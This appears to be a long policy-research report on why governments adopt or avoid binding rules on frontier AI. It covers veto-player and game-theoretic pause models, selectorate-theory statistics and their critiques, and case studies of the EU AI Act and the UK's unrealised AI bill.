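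Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy do not accumulate in the same companies. For example, a government might separate the firms that build large models from the firms that sell popular applications. Callander hopes that companies with opposing interests would then reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against each other. Callander and Li's finding that market competition makes such information harder to extract gives some reason to doubt this. Both remedies also need legislation, so a government has to adopt them while it still has the votes to overcome the industry's opposition.

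### Competition between jurisdictions

Companies can also move, or threaten to move, to escape a rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a sequence of decisions. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule more aggressively or tolerates the evasion. Companies facing tougher enforcement may then leave the market. The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

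The company and the government each choose based on what they expect the other to do next. Suppose compliance costs a company 10, and tougher enforcement would cost it 15. If enforcing costs the government 5 and brings it 8 in political benefit, it will enforce, so the company complies from the start. If domestic lobbying cuts the benefit to 4, the government will tolerate evasion and the company has no reason to comply. A government that foresees this may not pass the rule.

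When several countries are involved, governments also compete for investment, and companies can play one off against another. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral has partially succeeded in shaping EU regulation to suit its private goals, and that American technology companies have done the same at home. They describe four possible outcomes: national regimes that tolerate some evasion, international harmonisation, a single strict jurisdiction whose rules companies follow everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), and a fragmented market in which each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost. They expect strategic fragmentation, with some cooperation where interests align. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs.

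A frontier AI developer's threat to leave a country probably works better against a rule on training than against a rule on sales. The developer can train its models elsewhere and still sell them in that country, but it can't avoid a rule on sales without giving up the customers there. This would help explain why the European Union, which has few frontier developers but a large market, applies its rules to models that companies place on its market.

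### Veto players and two-level games

A lobby can block a new law by persuading a single veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law, such as a second chamber or a coalition party. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this concept in *Veto Players* (2002). A new law can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing one.

The bindingness scale can illustrate this if we treat its steps as evenly spaced. If the country has no rule (step 0) and each veto player wants the law as close as possible to its preferred point, a player who prefers point x will accept anything above 0 and below 2x.

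| Veto player | Preferred point | Steps it accepts | Steps that can pass once its consent is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Senate | 1.75 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| President | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Both chambers would accept mandatory reporting and mandatory evaluation, but the president's veto rules them out and leaves only a voluntary pledge. Adding a court that prefers point 2 would change nothing, because the court also accepts the pledge. The number of veto players therefore predicts little unless we also know what they want.

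Veto players also protect laws already in force. If mandatory evaluation (step 3) were the law, the assembly would refuse any change, even if the Senate and president disliked the rule. An executive order lacks this protection, which is why Trump could revoke Executive Order 14110 without a vote in Congress. So a country with many veto players may be slow both to adopt a binding rule and to abandon it.

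Robert Putnam's 1988 article on "two-level games" extends the idea to treaties. A government bargains with other governments at one level and needs approval at home at the other. Putnam called the agreements that could win approval at home a country's win-set, and a treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose another country will sign only at step 2 or above. If only the assembly and Senate had to approve, the two countries could agree on step 2 or 3, but the president's veto leaves no overlap.

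But a treaty can change what veto players want. A president who prefers 0.75 because he fears foreign competition might prefer 2 if the competitor accepted the same rule. He would then accept steps 1 to 3, and agreement would be possible again. Putnam also saw that a small win-set can help in bargaining, because a negotiator can credibly say that the legislature will accept nothing more. This gives governments a reason to exaggerate domestic opposition, so a government's claim that voters would never accept a treaty is weak evidence of what they would accept.

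### Models of states as single actors

Many models of an AI race leave out domestic politics and give each country one set of preferences. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses such a model to ask when two rivals could sustain a pause in frontier development. One rival is six months ahead and worries that the follower will secretly restart development and overtake it. A secret programme would take 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later, because compute keeps growing during the pause.

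In Gan's model, a country gets these payoffs from a joint pause (C) and a race (R):

C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

Y is the value of surviving, Z is the extra value of strategic control, and χ is the country's share of that control. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ under a joint pause and p₂ in a race. Pausing subtracts d from a country's payoff, and racing subtracts c. With Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, p₀ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.4, d = 0.2 and c = 0.8, a pause is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0. A secret advance that the rival never answers is worth T = 3.2, so each country is tempted to cheat.

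Monitoring can deter cheating, but neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. If η is the cost per unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27, a pause needs each country to have at least

η × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / (C − R)

months to respond to a secret advance. That comes to 6.89 months in the example, and the follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9. After that date the countries would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring. Gan chose the national values for illustration and does not offer the date as a forecast.

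Domestic politics could change almost every number in the formulas, because the government makes the choice and may value things differently from the country as a whole. A ruling party that depends on AI companies for donations, or on data centres for jobs, would assign a higher cost to pausing. A government could also ignore the development costs that a pause saves, because private investors pay most of them. Voters who fear AI could lead the government to see a race as more dangerous. In the table, the results for the first row and for monitoring costs are Gan's, and the others come from putting new values into the same formulas.

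| Assumption | Gain from a joint pause | Response time needed (months) | How long the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 1.5 | 6.9 | To month 18.9 |
| Pausing costs one government 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 | Never |
| One government ignores all development costs | 0.9 | 26.8 | Never |
| Firms' resistance to inspection doubles monitoring costs | 1.5 | 13.8 | Never |
| Cheaper inspection halves monitoring costs | 1.5 | 3.4 | To month 31.8 |
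| Both governments put p₂ at 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | To about month 28 |

A modest change in one country's politics is enough to rule out the agreement from the start. Greater fear of a race helps sustain the agreement, but only up to a point. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race above about 53%, each would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the other cheating, so the threat to restart, which holds the agreement together, would no longer be credible. Gan finds a similar effect using the much higher risks in the scenario behind his model, under which a pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

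Gan's example also keeps national values fixed over time. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so it would include at least one US congressional election. A new majority might assign different values to the same outcomes. Each country would have to consider who might come to govern the other before the pause ends.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion with a similar kind of model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. If losing control would be harmful enough, pausing serves each state's own interest whatever its rival does. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

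None of these four variables is domestic, but Roussel and colleagues rely partly on opinion polls to argue that states increasingly see losing control as very harmful. Polls support that claim only if public fear becomes government policy, which is the step Olson doubted. Callander takes Olson to mean that the weight of the interest groups on each side is a better guide to political outcomes than polls are.

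### Simulated politicians

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, bring domestic incentives back in by asking language models to play the people involved. Their benchmark tests predictions about AI policies against public records. An appendix describes an earlier pilot in which simulated politicians, voters, companies and security agencies reacted to proposed AI rules. Each simulated stakeholder weighed a proposal by

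U = α(re-election) + β(party) + γ(economy) + δ(national security) + ε(safety)

where the Greek letters are weights and safety usually carries little of the total. Each stakeholder gave a position from −2 to +2 and said how much the issue mattered to it. A simulated government then weighted the answers by electoral power and estimated the chance of adoption.

In a separate check, Le and colleagues coded eleven real measures by industry cost and public salience, drawing on polls for the salience scores. Mean salience was 0.68 for the six adopted measures and 0.47 for the five rejected ones. All three measures with high salience and low cost passed, while four of the five high-cost measures failed.

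Most of the difference in salience comes from three adopted measures that ban, or require disclosure of, election deepfakes, AI-voiced robocalls and non-consensual AI imagery. Without them, the adopted measures average 0.52, close to the figure for the rejected ones. The other three adopted measures are an anti-discrimination law, an executive safety directive and the transparency duties of a "regulatory union", evidently the EU. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what gets rules on frontier training adopted.

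The pilot also changed the circumstances of real decisions to see whether the model's predictions changed. When a vetoed frontier-licence bill came up one week after an imagined catastrophic AI attack, the estimated chance of adoption rose to 0.82. In the ordinary test, the model's estimated chance of adoption for a frontier safety-testing and liability bill from an "AI-hub state" had been 0.35. Le and colleagues also tested a licence for frontier training and a duty to report training runs in several imagined situations.

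| Situation | Licence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After an AI attack on the power grid | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shrinking economy, with AI driving growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Before an election | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The pattern is plausible, but the researchers had told the simulated politicians to care about re-election and the economy, so their support for popular, cheap rules is unsurprising. The predictions changed when the incentives did, which shows that the model follows its instructions but not that real politicians have those incentives or weigh them in that way. The exact probabilities also deserve little weight. The same 0.82 appears for an executive AI directive, a robocall ban and a comprehensive AI law, which suggests that the language model was defaulting to a familiar number.

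The same paper also simulates US chip export controls. Left to choose their partners, the simulated actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told them to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction.

The pilot was 77% accurate on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, which is better than chance. Accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear and 66% on the harder cases. But many of the decisions were well known, and a language model may have recognised them from its training data even though the researchers described them neutrally. Le and colleagues do not claim the pilot as a result of the paper, and say the main benchmark supersedes the adoption test.

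That benchmark uses real bills and their official outcomes. Its scores average the accuracy on adopted measures and the accuracy on failed ones. A language model given only the bill scored 0.80, while a simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86. Adding earlier political events raised the model's score to 0.89. The place where a bill is introduced therefore predicts its outcome better than the model does from the bill's text alone, which fits the idea that institutions matter. This result could also reflect how many bills legislators introduce without expecting them to pass. Of 558 AI-related bills in recent US Congresses, 14 became law. A fairer test is due after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027, when Le and colleagues plan to score 68 predictions they recorded while the measures were pending.

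## Cross-national statistics: does coalition size predict regulation?

Selectorate theory predicts that governments with larger winning coalitions (W) provide more public goods. Political scientists have tested this on thousands of country-years (each one country in one year). W predicts many public goods, but researchers dispute how much of the effect comes from coalition size and how much from other features of democracy. The closest evidence on regulation concerns the environment, where democracies make stronger commitments but do not clearly emit less. No one appears to have published a regression on binding rules for frontier AI, and such a regression would reveal little because so few countries host frontier developers.

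### Turning coalition size into a number

In most countries nobody can count the supporters a leader needs, so researchers infer W from institutions. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the book that sets out the theory in full, uses an index built mainly from Polity, a dataset that codes each country's institutions by year. A government gets one point for each condition it meets:

- It is not a military regime.
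- Its chief executive does not hold office by heredity or through a rigged, unopposed election.
- Recruitment to that office is open.
- Its party system is competitive.

Dividing the total by four gives a W of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The measure of the selectorate (S) is even cruder, with only three values for how the country selects its legislature.

These scores describe institutions rather than numbers of people. A democracy that meets all four conditions scores 1 whether its leader needs a quarter of the voters or half, so the index cannot explain why two fully competitive democracies choose different AI rules. The index also conflicts with the theory, which defines the winning coalition as part of the selectorate. W should therefore never exceed S, but *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) found that it did in 1,513 of 12,459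 observations.

Bormann and colleagues propose using ethnic groups' access to power instead. S becomes the share of the population outside groups that face political discrimination, and W the share belonging to groups represented in the executive. If the governing group has 60% of the population, a second group with 30% has no place in the executive but faces no discrimination, and a third with 10% does face it, then W is 0.6 and S is 0.9. The measure is continuous, and W can't exceed S. But it is informative only where ethnicity shapes politics, since a country where everyone shared the dictator's ethnicity would have a W of 1.

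Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, use a newer index based on V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that surveys country experts and covers nearly all countries since 1789. The index has four components: the autonomy of the body that monitors elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to forming or joining parties, and how far succession is open rather than hereditary or confined to the military or a single party. For each component, they subtract the average across all country-years and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. The mean of the four results is w, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1:

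W = (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

For example, a country with standardised scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 has a w of 0.5. If the lowest w on record were −2 and the highest 1.5, its W would be 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. This is the country's position between the two extremes, not the share of the selectorate its leader needs.

This index takes thousands of values, so it can distinguish between democracies. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) compares the index with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The index generally fits the data better, even among democracies alone, which makes it a promising predictor. But each of its components is also a feature of democracy, so a good fit does not show that coalition size is the cause.

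Neither institutional index measures who the coalition's members are or what they want. If AI companies joined or left a president's coalition, the country's W would stay the same. V-Dem describes more direct measures of the groups that support or oppose a government, including their social identity, location and size. But social groups are probably too broad a category to isolate a handful of AI companies.

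### The dispute over democracy

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested W against dozens of outcomes, including civil liberties, schooling, health, economic growth and corruption. The published results were strongly favourable. The book reported that life expectancy was about 13.5 years higher in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, and W appeared to predict outcomes better than democracy scores when both were in the same regression.

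Clarke and Stone traced much of this success to the way the book controlled for democracy. The book first predicted each country's democracy score from W and S. In the main regression, it then replaced democracy with the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed. The residual is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy share, which is a lot, since their correlation is about 0.8. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimated effect of W is the same as if the regression had omitted democracy. In a simple regression of government spending, the estimate is 7.76 either way.

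Restoring the original variables changed the sign of some effects. The table gives the estimated effect of moving from the smallest W to the largest, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Observations | Published effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending (% of GDP) | 2,373 | +2.32 (0.99) | −4.47 (1.74) |
| Savings (%) | 3,942 | +12.64 (0.93) | −2.58 (1.51) |

The savings result shows how the error arises. Leaving a variable out shifts the estimate for W by that variable's own effect times its slope on W. For democracy, the shift is −7.74 × 1.01, or about −7.8. The book also used residuals for national income, which shifted the estimate by 6.24 × 3.69, or about +23. Together the shifts add 15.2, turning −2.6 into the published 12.6, so the treatment of income distorted the estimate more than the treatment of democracy did.

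Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and five more became significant with the opposite sign. The book's method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70. Its estimate of the gap in life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected gap is about three years. A few results became stronger, including those for trade and the number of doctors, but the results for economic growth and civil liberties, which were central to the book, did not hold up. Using a different measure of W/S, Clarke and Stone found two significant results that supported the theory and ten that contradicted it.

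In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion. Their new tests used no residuals and controlled for elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). W was significant and had the predicted sign for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy.

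The two teams can reach opposite results from similar data because they hold different things constant. To simplify, let a democracy score D be the sum of W and everything else in it, E, such as legal limits on the executive. Suppose that the true effects on some public good are 2 for W and 3 for E. Then

Y = 2W + 3E = 3D − W

A regression on W and E gives W an effect of +2, but a regression on W and D gives it −1, because a country with a higher W and the same total score D must have a lower E. So the negative signs in the corrected results may mean only that the other parts of democracy matter more than coalition size, not that larger coalitions reduce public goods.

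The regression on W and E is closer to the right test of selectorate theory, but it still attributes to W the effects of anything that accompanies large coalitions and is missing from E, such as a free press. The most favourable results also come from the theory's own developers. W therefore seems to predict public goods reasonably well, but the evidence that coalition size produces them is weaker. None of the outcomes that Clarke and Stone re-estimated is a rule on an industry, so even a firm result would not show whether W predicts regulation.

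### Environmental rules

Environmental rules resemble rules for frontier AI more closely than spending on schools or hospitals does. In both, the costs fall heavily on particular industries, while the benefits reach everyone and may arrive years later. Part of the harm comes from abroad. Because every country has emissions to limit, researchers have far more cases to compare than they do for AI.

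Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They measured a country's political commitment to limiting climate change (policy output) separately from its emissions (policy outcomes). Democracy had a positive effect on commitment, but its effect on emissions was ambiguous. Neumayer (2002) had also linked democracy to commitment, finding that democracies were more likely to join international environmental agreements.

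The gap has several plausible explanations. A government can win praise as soon as it signs a treaty, whereas cutting emissions raises costs for firms and prices for voters. One country's cuts also do little for its own climate if others keep emitting. Power stations last for decades, so a study covering 15 years may end before a serious policy has much effect.

The finding suggests that democracy might predict which governments pass AI rules without predicting how much those rules change what developers do. The bindingness scale records the powers a government has enacted, so it is closer to Bättig and Bernauer's measure of commitment than to their measure of emissions. A country could reach step 4 without ever restricting a model. A gap between rules and their effects would also be harder to detect for AI, because researchers have annual estimates of each country's emissions but no comparable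 figure for the danger from its AI models.

Democracy is also a broader concept than coalition size. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, which Cao and Ward published in 2015, deals with W directly and argues that its effect on environmental public goods is conditional on other things, including what the state is able to carry out. One way to put that into a regression is to let the effect of W vary with state capacity, C:

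Y = a + b₁W + b₂C + b₃(W × C)

The effect of W is then b₁ + b₃C. If b₁ is 0 and b₃ is 2, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest adds nothing where C is 0 and adds 2 where C is 1. A regression without the interaction term would give an estimate between 0 and 2, which would be wrong for both kinds of country.

A study of AI rules would probably need to account for state capacity, since few governments employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. To separate the effects of coalition size and state capacity, it would need to include countries with large coalitions and weak states, and countries with small coalitions and strong states. This is feasible with 185 countries, but if the study included only countries that host frontier developers, most of the combinations would have no cases.

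### What the data on AI laws count

Most data on national AI policy measure activity rather than binding duties. The Stanford AI Index counts laws that mention artificial intelligence, and the OECD's policy observatory lists national strategies and other initiatives. Both help track how much attention governments pay to AI, but a simple count gives a law that funds research the same weight as one that makes developers test their models. Japan's AI Promotion Act and the EU's AI Act would each count as one law, although only the EU's can lead to fines for a frontier developer. A count of new AI laws would also omit Executive Order 14110, because it imposed its reporting duty under an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950.

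Such counts could even rank two governments in the wrong order. A legislature that passes ten narrow laws, on topics like research grants and AI in schools, would score ten times higher than one that passes a single act covering every frontier developer. Finding that W predicts the number of AI laws would therefore not show whether it predicts mandatory evaluation.

McIlvaney's undergraduate thesis is mainly useful as a guide to the available datasets. Another study, a set-theoretic analysis of 30 developing countries, examines AI development, not regulation. The set-theoretic method identifies combinations of conditions that nearly always accompany an outcome, instead of estimating each variable's average effect. It would suit research on AI rules if, for example, a large coalition led to regulation only in countries with no frontier industry to protect.

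Set-theoretic methods also run short of cases as researchers add conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions produce 16 possible combinations, so 30 countries would average fewer than two per combination. One unusual country could then determine what the study concludes about all countries with the same combination.

### Four host countries

A more direct test would be to place every country on the bindingness scale and check whether W predicts its step. The most informative comparison is among countries with frontier developers, because elsewhere a rule would burden few domestic companies. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, includes developers from only four countries: the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and France (Mistral).

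Two of these four countries have large coalitions and two have small ones. Even if both large-coalition countries had binding rules and neither of the others did, that pattern would arise by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two countries out of four. Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty. The actual record shows no pattern. France, which has a large coalition, and China, which has a small one, both have binding rules on AI, while the US federal government and Saudi Arabia rely mainly on pledges and strategies.

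A study needs many countries to detect a moderate effect. The table gives the weakest correlation that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. The figures come from a standard approximation, which is rough for the smallest samples.

| Countries | Where the number comes from | Weakest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Home countries of the developers on Epoch AI's list | 0.99 |
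| 8 | Jurisdictions that Prabhakar and colleagues compared | 0.85 |
| 30 | Set-theoretic study of developing countries | 0.49 |
| 185 | Bättig and Bernauer | 0.20 |

With eight countries, the link between W and binding rules would have to be stronger than the one between W and democracy itself.

These figures also assume that no other variables need controlling for, but income clearly does. In Clarke and Stone's savings example, the slope of 3.69 for the logarithm of GDP implies that GDP is about 40 times higher at the top of the W scale than at the bottom. Rich countries tend to have more state capacity, including specialists who could enforce a rule, but they also have more AI companies to oppose it, so ignoring income could bias the estimated effect of W in either direction. Controlling for income, however, makes that estimate less precise. A control variable with a correlation of 0.8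 with W leaves only 36% of the variation in W (1 − 0.8²) from which to estimate its effect. Thirty countries would then provide about as much information as 11 without the control.

Governments do not decide independently of one another. The AI Act applies in all 27 EU member states because of one legislative decision. Imagine that outside the EU, 3 of 10 large-coalition countries and 9 of 30 small-coalition countries have binding rules, so coalition size makes no difference. If a researcher adds the EU members as 27 separate large-coalition countries, the share of large-coalition countries with binding rules rises from 30% to 81%. Counting the EU as a single large-coalition case gives 36%, but V-Dem scores individual countries, so the researcher would then have to work out a coalition-size score (W) for the EU as a whole.

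Copying between governments creates a milder version of the same problem. An event-history model can account for this by estimating the chance that a country without a rule will adopt one in a given year, with earlier adoption elsewhere as one of the causes. A Cambridge project on how AI policies spread addresses this kind of influence. But an event-history study of rules on frontier models would have very few adoptions to explain.

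Limiting the comparison to countries that host developers can also distort it. If strict rules drive developers abroad, the countries that still host them will tend to have weak rules, whatever the size of their coalitions. Including countries without developers could avoid this problem, but many of those countries have no reason to regulate frontier training, so their inaction would be poor evidence of what they would do if they had an industry.

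Following the same countries over several years wouldn't help much either. In a stable country W hardly changes from year to year, so each extra year adds little new information. Where W does change, it may be responding to events that also affect AI policy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders tend to enlarge their coalitions when they fear a revolution and shrink them when they fear a coup. On their account, an economic slump raises the risk of revolution. A slump could also make a government keener to protect a growing AI industry. W would then rise as AI rules weakened, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the larger coalition had weakened them.

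There are far more bills to study than countries, and GPS-BENCH, the benchmark described in the previous section, includes hundreds from the US Congress. But W was practically the same for all of these bills, so they can help explain which kinds of bill pass but not whether coalition size matters.

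## Democracies compared: the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

Because so few countries host frontier developers, comparing individual cases closely is more promising than regression. One established method is to compare governments that are alike in the factor the researcher wants to rule out. The European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan all have competitive elections, and their leaders depend on coalitions of millions of people. Selectorate theory therefore predicts nearly the same policy in all four. They have adopted very different rules on frontier AI, so something other than coalition size must explain most of the difference.

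| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Step on the bindingness scale |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | 4: the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | 3: developers must assess and reduce risks |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing with the AI Security Institute | 1: no statute on frontier models |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | 1: guidance without penalties |
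| Canada | Voluntary code on generative AI (2023) | 1: a binding bill lapsed in January 2025 |

With so few cases, the method can show that a cause does not always have the expected effect, but not that the cause never matters. Several explanations may also fit the same five results.

### The European Union: a duty added late and nearly removed

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 set no duties for general-purpose models. It treated AI as a matter of product safety and regulated systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants. The rapid adoption of ChatGPT after its release in November 2022 surprised European policymakers, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that covered general-purpose systems but left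 most of the detail for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted to put duties directly on the developers of large models.

In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected and circulated a joint paper. It proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate applications instead of the underlying models. To pass the law, the Council needed the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three countries together had almost half of the population, so they needed only one more government to reach the minimum of four required to block the law.

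France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023. Chun and colleagues note that President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced a funding round of about $500 million that same November, with money from large German companies including SAP and Bosch. Its management also argued against regulating the models themselves.

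It is harder to say how much difference the two companies made, because both governments already wanted a European alternative to American AI and the companies' arguments suited that aim. Italy joined the objection though it had no comparable developer, which suggests that worry about growth could lead a government to the same position without a national champion.

In December the negotiators kept the duties but limited who would bear the heaviest ones. Most developers of general-purpose models have to provide documentation and respect copyright. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this, unless their model poses systemic risk. The stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, reportedly a compromise between the 10^24 and 10^26 that the Parliament and the Commission had demanded. No model that Mistral had released by then came near that threshold, so the compromise had little effect on the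 French company at the time. Mistral has since exceeded the threshold, while Aleph Alpha stopped competing on large general models in 2024.

All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and the Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. Between the two votes, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard the company argue for leniency on the grounds of European independence.

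A model that passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

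By the time these powers began, the EU was loosening other parts of the Act. The "Omnibus" of July 2026, which Prabhakar and colleagues cite as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed many duties on high-risk uses, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

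Coalition makeup could explain that choice. High-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, whereas the duties on frontier models fall mainly on American companies. But the high-risk rules also depend on technical standards that were not ready, which was a practical reason for the delay. The Omnibus is consistent with European governments protecting their own industries, but it does not show that protection was the motive.

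### The United Kingdom: a promise without a bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, as saying that Labour would write the existing voluntary codes into law and require frontier developers to release their safety data. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative programme, repeated the aim but listed no bill to achieve it.

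The promise departed from a decade of British policy. Governments since 2016 had concluded that the country needed no AI law covering the whole economy, according to *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026), a briefing by Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for one. The government had published neither a draft nor a consultation by February 2026. In January 2026, the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and he declined to speculate about future legislation.

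Ministers put their effort into adoption instead. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, restated the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and promised a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create an "AI Growth Lab" for testing products (Kendall, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister answering cited the same bill and the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

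A change of prime minister did not revive the promise. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, merged the technology department into the business department, and let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier bill. The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower national security measures. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one was expected to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day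 On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from several parties and both chambers. On 14 September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It found that British law puts responsibility mainly on those who use AI systems rather than those who design them. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, and that developers work with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. These findings are the evidence for placing the country at step 1. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers, and the government had two months to reply (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month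 deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan gave his own reasons for not legislating. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, an AI lawyer, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or license. If they use unlicensed material, they risk a civil lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban.

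Breese also describes a case that shows how little copyright law can do about training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A British rule on training would also miss models trained abroad, but a rule on sales like the EU's would cover them if they were sold in Britain, so Narayan's argument about data centres is not a reason to do without a sales rule.

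A better explanation is that ministers expected the rule to slow growth. Jirotka and Grieman (2025) attributed the hesitation to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". In 2024, private investors put $4.5 billion into British AI and $109.1 billion into American AI, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite, so Britain had reason to court foreign companies. OpenAI gave ministers a warning in 2026 when it withdrew from a planned data centre, citing regulation and energy costs. Narayan disputed that either was prohibitive.

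American influence is also plausible, though the evidence is indirect and does not show that Washington asked Britain to drop the bill. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Later that year, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign urging Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules, City AM reported in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The AI Security Institute also depends on American cooperation for early access to the most capable models. The Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States, and Narayan announced in October 2026 that testing had resumed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This dependence might make the British government hesitate to impose duties on American developers.

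The delay has come despite Britain's expertise. The AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American equivalent, which receives about $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain therefore has one of the strongest teams for evaluating frontier models, but it has no legal power to make developers submit to evaluation. The European Commission acquired much greater powers when its evaluation unit had only 36 people.

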